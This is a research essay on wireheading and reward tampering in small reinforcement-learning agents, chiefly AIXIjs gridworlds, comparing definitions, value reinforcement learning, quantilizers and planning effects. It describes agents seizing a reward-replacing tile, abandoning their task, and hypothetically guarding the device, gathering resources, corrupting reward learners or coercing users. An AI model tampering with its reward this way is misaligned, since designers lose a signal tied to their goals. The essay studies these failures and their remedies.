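The AIXIjs agents are only slightly embedded. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey that Majha and colleagues draw on, describes agents that must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an embedded Bayesian agent has joint hypotheses about itself and its environment. The AIXIjs agents have no hypotheses about themselves, and neither the original tile nor the three new ones change the planner or how the agents update their beliefs.

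### Tampering or repair?

Suppose a robot with a dirty camera lens earns 1 point for each piece of dirt in its bin. It wipes the lens, sees better and collects more dirt, as its owner wants. But wiping the lens changes the observation function, and Majha and colleagues hold that an agent wireheads if it acts on anything other than the state. By that definition, the robot wireheads. If it always wipes the lens and a dualistic version of it never can, the two have no policy in common in this environment, so the robot's behavior fits the definition of a *strongly* vulnerable agent.

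Majha and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their definition "may erroneously include a few desirable cases" in which the agent corrects a human mistake. They find it hard to imagine an agent correcting its own reward function without a human involved, but easier to imagine one improving its observation function to achieve its goals. This second case doesn't fit their diagram, which shows no incentive to change the observation function when reward comes directly from the state, although the robot with the bin has that incentive.

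An agent that tampers with its reward function can even correct part of it. In a grid world that Everitt and colleagues describe, the designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out of it. By mistake, the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can visit a user who corrects both numbers, or change the numbers itself. An optimal reward maximizer changes the diamond reward to +1, leaves the rock reward at +1, and collects both. The designers wanted the diamond reward corrected, but the agent corrects it only because doing so increases its reward, and it leaves the rock reward wrong for the same reason.

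Two other definitions work better for the dirty lens. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as tampering with the input to its reward function if it pushes the relationship between the world and the observation outside the intended range. Wiping a lens brings the relationship back into that range. In the forum post *Defining AI wireheading*, an agent is wireheading only if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel and the channel then fails to measure the intended goal. An AI told to raise air pressure would be wireheading if it pumped air into small domes around the world's barometers, but not if it repaired a broken barometer.

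The agent with the rocks and diamonds is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues count its behavior as tampering because it breaks the condition that the agent should not touch the reward settings. The answer is less clear under the forum post's definition, because the reward was already a bad measure of the goal before the agent changed anything.

Both alternatives depend on what the designers intended, which the definition by Majha and colleagues leaves out. An agent's behavior can show that it went out of its way to change a sensor, but not whether the designers wanted the change. In AIXIjs, one could at least measure whether the agent spends more or less time on the real dispenser after using a tile. A repair tile should increase that time, and a wireheading tile should reduce it if it draws the agent away from the search.

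## Experiments with corrupted rewards and with agents designed to resist them

Aslanides and Majha's group tested their tiles only on agents that maximize reward. Two other experiments compare different kinds of agents. One, from 2016, compares a reward maximizer with an agent that treats reward as evidence of what its designers want. The other, from 2017, uses AIXIjs to compare ordinary learning algorithms with a quantilizer, which picks at random among options that look good enough.

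None of these agents approximates AIXI in the full sense. The 2016 agents take a single action, using beliefs that come mostly from their programmers. The 2017 agents learn from the rewards they receive and do not plan with a mixture of candidate environments. Aslanides lists Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, separately from the Bayesian agent that AIXIjs labels AIXI.

### Treating reward as evidence

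In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter distinguish an agent that maximizes reward from one that maximizes a utility function over states of the world. They illustrate the difference with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. The reward maximizer would enter it and the utility maximizer would not. But someone has to write the utility function, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. In value reinforcement learning, the agent instead uses its rewards to infer the right utility function.

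The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report the reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. Adding up $C(u)$ for all the utility functions that assign the value $r$ to state $s$ gives a second prediction, $C(r\mid s)$. So $B$ predicts what the sensor will report, and $C$ predicts what an honest sensor would report. To value an action $a$, the agent averages over the states it might reach and the rewards it might then see:

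$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,U(s,r)$$

Here $U(s,r)$ is the utility that the agent expects from state $s$ after the reward $r$ has updated its beliefs about $u$.

Using reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself prevent wireheading. Once the agent has seen the reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that assign $r$ to $s$, so $U(s,r) = r$. It therefore ranks actions just as a reward maximizer does.

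Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The program assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1, the evidence will indicate that losing is good, and the program will count this as a utility of 1, so it chooses this over the neutral position.

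### The consistency condition

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, in every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

In the losing position, $C$ assigns probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$ to a reward of +1. With the sensor fixed at +1, $B$ assigns that reward probability 1, so the agent is not allowed to fix the sensor. It is allowed to take the losing position without fixing the sensor, but the expected utility is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so it chooses the neutral position.

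The proof that the condition works in general takes two steps. First, average the agent's future belief in a utility function $u$ over the rewards it might see. After a reward $r$, Bayes' rule multiplies $C(u)$ by the ratio of $C(r\mid s,u)$ to $C(r\mid s)$, so the average is

$$C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

The condition lets $B(r\mid s)$ and $C(r\mid s)$ cancel, and the remaining terms $C(r\mid s,u)$ sum to 1 because each utility function assigns exactly one reward to a state. Second, put this result into the formula for $V(a)$, which becomes

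$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent cannot gain by changing the reward. It can still learn from the reward it receives. For example, if the chess program loses without tampering and receives −1, it becomes certain that losing is bad. But it cannot choose an action that shifts its beliefs in a direction it can predict.

The condition doesn't rule out all tampering. In the neutral position the honest reward is always 0, so the program could fix its sensor at 0 and still satisfy the condition, but it would gain nothing. Everitt and Hutter say the program could also swap +1 and −1 in this example. This is true only in the neutral position, because in the losing position the swap would exchange probabilities of one third and two thirds.

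The proof is short because the condition already assumes most of what needs to be proved. Without it, the agent would wirehead like any other reward maximizer. The condition's advantage is that designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading. The agent compares two of its own predictions, which it can do even if its designers cannot interpret its internal model of the world.

### A test with 20 states

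Everitt and Hutter tested the idea on a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four reward sensors: one was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions were built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and simpler functions had higher starting probabilities. The agent could go directly to any state.

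The reward maximizer always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at 3. The value reinforcement learner first computed $C(u)$ from two states whose sensors were known to be untampered, then chose among the actions that met the condition. Under most parameter settings, those actions led only to states with untampered sensors, but under the others, at least one must have led to a state with a tampered sensor.

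The comparison is clean because both agents faced the same choices and knew equally well what each sensor would report, so they differed only in their rule for choosing. Like the planner in the AIXIjs demonstration, the reward maximizer chose a tampered state that it had never tried. But its choice was close to inevitable, because it picked whatever had the highest expected reward, and a quarter of the states were certain to report the highest possible reward.

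### Where the beliefs come from

The experiment avoids the hardest part of the proposal, finding a $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter describe two approaches to this problem but leave it open.

The first is to derive $C(u)$ from what the agent predicts in states where its designers know the reward is uncorrupted. This takes at least as many such states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. With ten functions and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. With a million functions and the same seven rewards, it would take at least 143,000.

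The second approach is to start from $C(u)$ and specify how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter fear this will usually be too hard. If designers could do it, they could have the agent maximize the undistorted reward, and would probably need no further protection against wireheading.

The condition is also so strict that an honest action would fail it if $C$ gave a reward a probability of 0.66 and $B$ gave the same reward 0.67. A looser condition would allow honest actions despite small errors, but it might also allow some tampering. Everitt and Hutter ask how much error their result can tolerate, and how to extend it from a single action to a whole sequence.

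### When the agent doesn't know which rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied agents without such helpful beliefs. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward and doesn't know where the two differ. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. The model treats wireheading, faulty sensors and badly written scoring rules as the same problem.

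If there is no limit on how rewards can be false, no agent can do well in every world. For any world, there is another with the same observed rewards in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. The robot might suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but the reward it gets for baking cakes could be the false one.

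Everitt and colleagues also prove that treating reward as evidence can fail even under much more favorable assumptions. Suppose that at most two states have false rewards, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. After exploring, an agent that maximizes expected *true* reward will usually settle on one state. But its observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and a state with a very low observed reward has the highest. With ten states, the agent could get 0.9 less true reward per step than an agent that knew the true rewards.

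The value reinforcement learner avoided this problem because it considered only ten utility functions, so its beliefs about two honest states determined its beliefs about all the others. In the 2017 proof, an agent can infer little about the reward in one state from the reward in another.

### Quantilization

The 2017 paper's remedy for agents with no better evidence is quantilization, an idea that Jessica Taylor had proposed the year before. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. If $n$ states pass the threshold and at most $q$ of them have false rewards, its expected true reward is at least

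$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{n}\right)$$

A reward maximizer goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may well be false. The quantilizer is likely to avoid states with false rewards if they are a small minority of the states with high observed rewards. If one state in 1,000 has a false reward and high true rewards are common, a well-chosen threshold keeps the expected loss to about 0.06 per step.

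Everitt and colleagues tested agents with corrupted rewards in AIXIjs, on a grid with 25 states. Four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. A blue tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. It took the action with the highest estimate 90 percent of the time and otherwise acted at random. Softmax Q-learning picks among all the actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimates. The last column of the table is the observed reward minus the true reward, which equals the share of time spent on the blue tile, the only place where the two differ.

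| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward | Time on the blue tile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 91% |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.657 | 0.111 | 55% |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 | 18% |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 | 26% |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 | 15% |

An agent that picked one of the 25 tiles at random and stayed there would have earned an average true reward of about 0.22. Both kinds of Q-learning did worse, so learning to increase the observed reward lowered their true reward. The extra randomness in softmax helped only a little, because it made the agent less reliable at reaching any tile, good or bad.

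At all three thresholds, the same five tiles appear to give enough reward, and four of them are real goals. A random choice among the five should earn an average of $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, which is about what the quantilizers earned. The differences between the thresholds are therefore probably due to chance. Rewards also vary widely between runs, because a quantilizer that picks the blue tile, which should happen in about one run in five, stays there and earns almost nothing.

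Everitt and colleagues report that with only one goal tile, the quantilizer earned an average true reward of just 0.049 at a threshold of 0.8. Some decline is expected because half of the tiles that look good are now false, but a random choice between two tiles should still earn about 0.45, and the formula guarantees at least 0.4. The program probably differed from the simple definition of a quantilizer.

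AIXIjs also offers SARSA for this experiment, with a command for 20 runs of a million steps. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA updates its estimates using the action it takes next rather than the best one available. It learns from the same observed rewards, so it would probably end up on the blue tile too, but the 2017 paper gives no figures for it.

### Learning from a visit and planning ahead

Q-learning and the Bayesian planner in Aslanides's demonstration both ended up on a blue tile, but they got there in different ways. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate for the action it has just taken:

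$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent has no reason to go to the blue tile until it happens to step on it. The first time it does, its estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it steps onto the neighboring tile it came from, the estimate for that move rises to $0.5\times(0.1+0.9\times0.5)=0.275$. Over many visits, the higher estimates spread outward from the blue tile one step at a time.

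The agent took a million steps on 25 tiles, an average of 40,000 per tile, so it was almost certain to find the blue tile by accident. The Bayesian planner got the information from its programmer and went straight to a tile it had never entered.

The 2017 grid is also the closest published experiment to a blue tile with a capped reward, since the tile appeared to give only slightly more than a goal. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Everitt and colleagues used, an agent already on a goal tile would gain by leaving only if the blue tile were within two steps. Yet the results varied so little between runs that the Q-learning agent must have ended up on the blue tile every time. The layout of the grid and the agent's random moves probably both contributed. The result shows that an agent can prefer a false reward far smaller than the one in Aslanides's demonstration.

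Comparing the two experiments doesn't show whether planning makes wireheading more likely, because they used different grids, rewards and kinds of blue tile. Aslanides also compared Q-learning with Thompson sampling, which picks one candidate environment at random according to the agent's beliefs and follows the best plan for it for a while. Thompson sampling did better, but that comparison was about exploration, not wireheading. Running Q-learning and the Bayesian planner on the same grid with the same blue tile would separate the two mechanisms. If planning matters, the planner should go directly to the tile on its first visit, while Q-learning should first reach it by wandering.

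The difference between the tiles matters most for the quantilizer. In the 2017 grid, the blue tile gives a false reward only while the agent stands on it. The tile in Aslanides's demonstration changes every later reward. A quantilizer that has to visit every tile before choosing would certainly trigger it, and every tile it entered afterward would appear to give the maximum. It could then do little better than choose among them at random. One open question Everitt and colleagues list is false rewards that the agent itself can cause, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. They also say their more general quantilizer, for worlds where the agent can't stay in a good state, needs too much data and computation to be practical.

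### Better evidence about the true reward

A Q-learning agent learns the reward of a tile only by standing on it, so it cannot check the blue tile's reward from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues therefore also propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there whether standing in the shower has any value. If at most $q$ states can give false readings, the agent can find the true reward of any state that it can assess from more than $2q$ states by taking a majority vote. With one faulty state, three are enough. One is enough if the designers know that its readings are reliable.

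In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter argue that better evidence alone isn't enough. An agent may learn from such feedback that replacing its reward function is bad, but if it still maximizes the reward signal it will receive, the replacement can give it enough reward to outweigh any punishment. So the agent must also judge its plans with its current reward function. Even then, it might be able to feed false data to the system that learns the reward function, accept some punishment at first, and eventually cause the system to reward the wrong thing.

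In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyze an agent that tries to maximize the intended reward directly and uses information from people only to learn what that reward is. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence this information is to make it more informative. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent that trusts the user would visit the user as soon as possible, learn that the intended reward is for diamonds, and collect them.

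This agent has much the same difficulty as the value reinforcement learner. It never observes the intended reward, so its designers must specify both its initial beliefs about that reward and how the user's information relates to it. Its conclusions are very sensitive to both. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally, but data the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption.

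Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that avoids part of this problem. It predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximizes that function. Tampering with the actual reward function would not help it, because it maximizes the function it would have had without the tampering. The agent needs a good causal model of how users update its rewards, and the calculation can require a lot of computing power. Both agents may also seek more information than people are willing to give, and could try to get it by forcibly interrogating the user.

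## Which predicted behaviors appeared, which did not, and why

The reward maximizers in AIXIjs showed three of the six behaviors that theory predicts for an ideal agent. The other three could not have appeared because the researchers left necessary elements out of the grid or the agent's model. The table covers Aslanides's original blue tile and the three tiles that Majha and colleagues added.

| Prediction | Result | Main reason |
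|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent prefers the device | Seen, but not in every run | The planner sometimes failed to find the tile |
| 2. It plans to use the device before trying it | Seen | The agent's model already contained the tile's effect |
| 3. It abandons the task | Seen | The tile paid far more than searching, and afterward every action paid the same |
| 4. It experiments to learn what the reward depends on | Impossible | The model held no rival hypotheses about the source of the reward |
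| 5. It guards the device | Impossible | Nothing in the grid threatened the reward |
| 6. It gathers resources to guard the device | Impossible | The grid contained no resources |

These results apply only to agents that plan with a model. The Q-learning agent in the 2017 experiment on corrupted rewards also came to prefer a blue tile and neglect its task, but only after stepping on the tile by accident.

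### Missing from the agent or missing from the world

One way to explain why a predicted behavior did not appear is to imagine AIXI itself in the same grid, with unlimited computing power and every computable environment in its model class. If AIXI would show the behavior, the approximation removed it from the AIXIjs agent. If even AIXI could not show it, the grid environment made it impossible.

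The missed opportunities in the first row come from the approximation. An ideal planner with the same model would have headed for the tile from the first step.

The approximation is also the main reason the agent did not experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes the kind of model class an agent would need to do so. In one of its world-models, the reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford. In a more benign one, wireheading earns little because it does not satisfy the operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from testing which model is correct, as with the magic box. The candidate models in AIXIjs differ only in where they place the dispenser, so the agent has no such question to settle, whereas AIXI would have many rival hypotheses in the same grid.

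Even AIXI could not have tested the blue tile properly in this environment. The only way to test the tile is to step on it, and its effect is permanent, so the agent cannot go back to its old strategy if the result is worse. A second tile that replaced the reward for only one step would have let the agent try the effect without making it permanent.

Nothing in the grid gave the agent a reason to guard the device. AIXIjs does have trap tiles, which hold the agent forever and normally give a reward of −5 per step. But the blue tile replaces every later reward with the maximum, presumably including the trap's, so a wireheaded agent could sit in a trap without losing reward. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent with something to lose might look for a safe state before using the delusion box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. An AIXIjs agent can only move in four directions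 or stand still.

The model class may also have prevented a weaker kind of guarding, in which the agent avoids tiles it has not yet visited in case one of them restores the old rewards. The AIXIjs agent has no reason to do this, because every model in the class predicts that the new reward will last, which makes the agent certain of it. AIXI could never be certain, so it might avoid those tiles, though in such a small grid this would look much like sitting still.

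Gathering resources is the clearest example of a predicted behavior that the environment made impossible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. In the grid, the agent cannot move the walls or pick up the dispenser, so more computing power would not have led it to gather resources.

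### How many simulations the planner needs

Aslanides tested the planner separately from the wireheading demonstration, using AIμ so that learning would not affect the result. On the standard grid, an agent that ran very few simulations per action never found the dispenser. Average reward approached the optimum as the number of simulations grew, and about 400 per action seemed a realistic minimum.

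AIξ, the agent in the blue-tile run, needs more simulations because sampling from many candidate environments makes them noisier, so the default of 600 is not many.

Lengthening the horizon did little by itself, because a planner that looks further ahead also needs far more simulations. Aslanides describes this result but gives no figures.

Aslanides also used a simpler environment, the chain, to test whether an agent can wait for a distant reward. The agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 at once and returns the agent to the start of the chain. The other, taken six times in a row, gives nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Waiting earns an average of about 167 per step. AIμ found this policy when its horizon was at least six steps, and a worse one when its horizon was shorter.

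The chain is much easier to search than the grid. A random sequence of six choices between two actions is correct one time in 64, so 600 playouts almost always include the correct sequence. On the grid, the chance of randomly choosing a particular six-step route was one in 15,625.

The exploration constant $C$, which sets how readily the planner simulates actions that look worse, also affected the agent's behavior. At 0.01, the agent kept taking the small reward. At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, it played optimally, and at 1, 5 and 10, it found the large reward but not reliably. The default for the grids is 1, which is another possible cause of missed opportunities. However, the best value depends on the size of the rewards, so these results don't show that 1 was wrong for the blue tile.

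Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, ran AIμ on a chain with the same rewards. They also set $C$ to 0.01, but used 10,000 simulations per action and a horizon of 10. With a discount factor of 0.6 or more, their agent waited every time and earned 33,000 over 200 steps, against 792 for an agent that always took the small reward. So a constant that is too low for 600 simulations can work with 10,000. In another test they used 100,000 simulations and shortened the horizon to seven, which they say is the minimum the agent needs to notice the large reward. Aslanides's minimum was six, but the difference may only be in how they counted.

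More simulations did not remove every error. With a discount factor of 0.4, the large reward is worth about 10.2 to an agent at the start of the chain, while any plan that begins with the small reward is worth at most about 8.1. An ideal planner would therefore wait, but Lamont and colleagues' agent took the small reward every time. At 0.5, where waiting has a larger advantage, it switched back and forth between the two. An approximate agent can be more short-sighted than its discount factor implies, so it might ignore a distant reward device.

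### Why a longer horizon could still produce consistent wireheading

In 2019, Majha and colleagues reported that their agents wireheaded consistently once the horizon was long enough. Aslanides found that a longer horizon changed little, but I think the two results are compatible because looking for a dispenser and reaching a blue tile make different demands on the planner.

The search can go well with a short horizon, but the planner ignores the blue tile until it comes within range. A short horizon also limits the Thompson sampling agent, which plans as if the dispenser were certainly in one randomly chosen place. Aslanides found that the agent does nothing useful when that place is beyond the horizon. Aslanides and colleagues later gave both this agent and AIξ a horizon of 10 and a tenth of a second per action, and the gap between them narrowed. They changed the horizon and the time per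 action together, so the longer horizon may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

A longer horizon puts more of the grid within reach. From the corner of an empty 10-by-10 grid, 27 of the other 99 tiles are within six steps, and 78 are within 12. On the 20-by-20 grids, the largest that Majha and colleagues used, only 90 of the other 399 tiles are within 12 steps of the corner.

It also gives each simulation more chances to stumble onto the tile. Suppose the blue tile is six steps away on open ground, the planner runs 600 playouts, and every action in them is random. With a horizon longer than six steps, a playout can waste a few steps and still arrive. Counting all the routes on a grid without walls gives these chances that at least one playout reaches the tile:

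| Planning horizon | Tile six steps away in a straight line | Tile three across and three down |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 4% | 54% |
| 8 | 19% | 95% |
| 10 | 46% | more than 99% |
| 12 | 73% | more than 99% |

To reach 73 percent with a six-step horizon, the planner would need about 20,500 playouts instead of 600. Doubling the horizon to 12 steps reaches the same 73 percent with about a seventeenth of the simulated steps. Walls don't necessarily make this harder. In a long, straight corridor one tile wide, the chance with a 12-step horizon is about 98 percent, because bumping into a side wall doesn't move the agent off course.

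The real planner is not purely random, so the exact percentages will differ. The agent also replans after every step, so it is more likely to wirehead at some point in a run than at any single decision.

A longer horizon can have this large an effect without more simulations only because the blue tile's reward is so large. If the planner simulates an action 120 times and reaches the tile once, for a single step, the average for that action is about $7.5\times10^{13}$. No other reward in the grid comes close, so the planner does not need an accurate estimate. If the tile gave a reward of 100, reaching it once would raise the average by less than 1, and random variation in the simulated dispenser rewards could easily hide that difference. Aslanides's warning about long horizons would apply again if the tile's reward were capped.

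So both findings can be right. Majha and colleagues may also have raised the sample budget, but they mention only the longer horizon, which could have been enough on open ground.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) list myopia among the proposed ways to avoid wireheading. Limited computing power made the AIXIjs agent myopic, but it still wireheaded once it was close to the tile. A short horizon helps only when taking control of the reward requires more steps than the agent considers.

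### A belief that keeps the agent in its corner

An agent's starting beliefs, as well as its planning, can keep it away from a reward. In another AIXIjs demonstration, AIξ starts out 99 percent sure that the tiles next to it are traps, although the grid has none. The agent stays in its corner for the whole run and never collects a positive reward. This illustrates Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's 2015 proof that a dogmatic prior, meaning a badly chosen set of starting beliefs, can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly.

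The agent's choice is reasonable given what it believes. Waiting costs 1 per step and a trap costs 5, so over six steps waiting costs 6 and being trapped costs 30. If $G$ is the total reward the agent could expect in the 1 percent case where the next tile is safe, moving is worthwhile only if

$$0.01\,G - 0.99\times 30 > -6,$$

which requires $G$ to be more than 2,370. The most that a dispenser could pay in six steps is 600. A longer horizon would not help, because the cost of the trap grows along with the possible rewards. More simulations would not help either. The problem is in the beliefs, and the agent never gets the evidence that would correct them because it never moves.

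Suppose the agent were 99 percent sure that the blue tile was a trap and gave a 1 percent chance that it works as Aslanides built it. One step onto the tile would then have an expected reward of about $9\times10^{13}$, and an ideal planner would go there at once. The AIXIjs planner might take longer. If it simulated the move 120 times, there would be about a 70 percent chance that the tile worked in at least one simulation, so the planner would probably find such a case within a decision or two.

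With a reward of 100 per step, the same belief would work as a safeguard. If the agent's only alternative were to wait next to the tile, it would step on the tile only if it thought the chance of it working was above 3.8 percent. At 1 percent, it would stay away and never learn that the tile works. An agent that wrongly expected a harmless tile to give a reward of 100 would step on it and discover the mistake.

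Relying on a false belief would be a fragile way to prevent wireheading. MC-AIXI-CTW explores by taking random actions, so it could step on the tile by accident, whatever it believed. The designers would also have to know where the device was to put the false belief in the right place.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes an agent that gets a similar effect without a false belief. The agent judges a plan by the least favorable of the world-models it takes seriously, instead of averaging over them. If those include the benign model, in which wireheading is worth little, the agent values wireheading no more than that, however large the reward in the other model. Even a reward of $9\times10^{15}$ would not lead it to wirehead. Nobody seems to have tested this agent in an environment with a blue tile.

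### Entropy-seeking agents that earned more reward

Aslanides found that two agents not designed to maximize reward earned more of it than AIξ did, which casts some doubt on the software itself.

The Square and Shannon agents seek entropy, meaning that they prefer percepts to which their model assigns low probability. On the standard grid, this leads them to the dispenser. Once they have found it, its random rewards are the only thing they still can't predict, so they stay there and collect them as a side effect.

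That explains why they earned a lot of reward, but not why they earned more than an agent that was trying to earn it. All three agents had the same starting beliefs, discount factor, horizon and sample budget. Aslanides had expected that no Bayesian agent with the same model would get a higher average reward than AIξ.

Aslanides considered two explanations and found both implausible. The first was that the planner finds sources of entropy more easily than sources of reward, but the result was similar when Aslanides raised AIξ's budget to 2,000 simulations, well above that of the other agents. The second was a bug that affected only agents that plan for reward. It was hard to see where such a bug could be, because the agents' code differed only in the line that defines what each agent values. Aslanides could not rule out a bug, and the thesis leaves the question open.

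I think the first explanation is worth reconsidering. Suppose 60 tiles are equally likely to hold the dispenser, and the planner simulates a visit to one of them. It sees a reward only 1.25 percent of the time, so AIξ has to learn from rare successes. The Square agent can learn a little from every simulated visit, because its utility is minus the probability that its model gave to the percept. An unsurprising step on a tile that might hold the dispenser scores −0.9875, while a step on a tile known to be empty scores −1.

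I calculate that, for a single visit, AIξ needs about four times as many simulations to tell the two kinds of tile apart equally reliably, but raising its budget from 600 to 2,000 provides only 3.3 times as many. This could explain part of the gap, though the calculation covers only one step and I have not tested it.

Another possible clue comes from the 2017 conference paper, where Aslanides and colleagues found that AIξ did worse with a dispenser that always gave reward than with one that did so three times in four, even though a reliable dispenser should be easier to find. One visit settles whether a tile holds the reliable dispenser, so the agent quickly rules out all the tiles near it. With a short horizon, it then has no reason to go one way rather than another. Rejecting hypotheses therefore makes planning harder, which may also hurt AIξ with an unreliable dispenser, though more slowly.

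The two publications also report opposite results for AIξ. In the thesis, it earned considerably less with the model that treats each tile separately than with the one that varies only the dispenser's location, but in the conference paper it earned significantly more. The later paper does not comment on the reversal.

The possibility of a bug gives little reason to doubt that the agent preferred the blue tile, since a bug that made AIξ worse at pursuing reward would more likely cause it to miss the tile than to walk straight there. The missed opportunities are harder to interpret. Limited computing power is probably the main reason for them, but an undiscovered fault in the planner could have the same effect.

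### The knowledge-seeking agents and the blue tile

Ring and Orseau expected the knowledge-seeking agent to be the only one of their four that would not consistently use the delusion box. AIXIjs includes three knowledge-seeking agents (Square, Shannon and Kullback-Leibler), but neither Aslanides nor Majha and colleagues report running any of them with the blue tile. The most obvious comparison for testing the theory is therefore missing, even though the software already has both the agents and the tile.

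Aslanides did run the Square, Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents with a different distraction, a tile near the starting position that produces random percepts. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise for the rest of the run. The Kullback-Leibler agent ignored the noise because it gave the agent no information about the grid.

The failure resembles wireheading in that the agents found a steady source of what they valued and stopped doing what their designers wanted. It also matters for Ring and Orseau's prediction, because the agent they describe seeks improbable histories, much as the Square agent does. They assumed a world without randomness, where this is a good way to learn. In a noisy world, such an agent could avoid the delusion box and still get stuck watching a source of random noise, such as an untuned television.

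All three agents should avoid the blue tile, provided their models include its effect. The tile makes every reward the same, so an agent that steps on it before finding the dispenser can never find out where the dispenser is. The Kullback-Leibler agent should therefore avoid the tile while it is searching. Once it has found the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn and wanders at random, so it might step on the tile. The Square and Shannon agents should stay at the dispenser, because the blue tile would end the randomness that keeps them there.

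## What small demonstrations can and cannot establish

A single run in which an agent heads for the blue tile refutes the idea that only an uncomputable agent would wirehead. It is poor evidence of how often other systems would wirehead, because the programmer chose the tile's position, its effect and what the agent knew about it. Recent experiments on language models share some of these weaknesses but include controls that the AIXIjs demonstrations lacked.

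### What running the code adds

Programming forces researchers to settle details that a formal argument can leave open. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine small environments for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In one of them, an interruption stops the agent half the time on its way to a goal, and the agent can prevent this by pressing a button. Theorists had predicted that algorithms like Q-learning would be indifferent to interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button as predicted, but this depended on a small code change that made it learn from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had chosen.

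The blue tile similarly exposed an assumption. Ring and Orseau could assume their agent knew about the delusion box, but Aslanides had to write the equivalent knowledge into the program.

A demonstration can also test proposed remedies. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator in which agents collect apples. The program stores the reward as the distance between two blocks rather than in a separate channel, and the agent can pick up the blocks and carry them away. The agent can therefore tamper with the reward through the same physics that governs every other object, without a special tile.

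They summarize tests of three agents in this world:

- An ordinary reward learner went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.
- An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that chose each action by the advice it expected to receive about that action collected apples until it came right next to a block, then picked the block up and carried it around.

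The third agent looked only one step ahead, so it resembled the AIXIjs agent that ignored the blue tile until it was within six steps. Comparing the three results is more useful than any one of them alone, because it connects the tampering to how each agent used its feedback.

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". A remedy that fails there should not be trusted in the real world, but one that works there may still fail elsewhere. The blue tile could test the pessimistic agent described earlier in the same way. That agent judges each plan by the least favorable world-model it considers plausible.

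### Rates and discovery

One success in one run is compatible with almost any success rate above about 5 percent, and Aslanides presumably picked a run that illustrated the point. More runs would give a better estimate of the rate for that grid, but not for any other, because a designer can make the rate high or low by moving the device. In REALab, for example, agents did not explore enough to learn about tampering when the blocks were too far from the apples, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.

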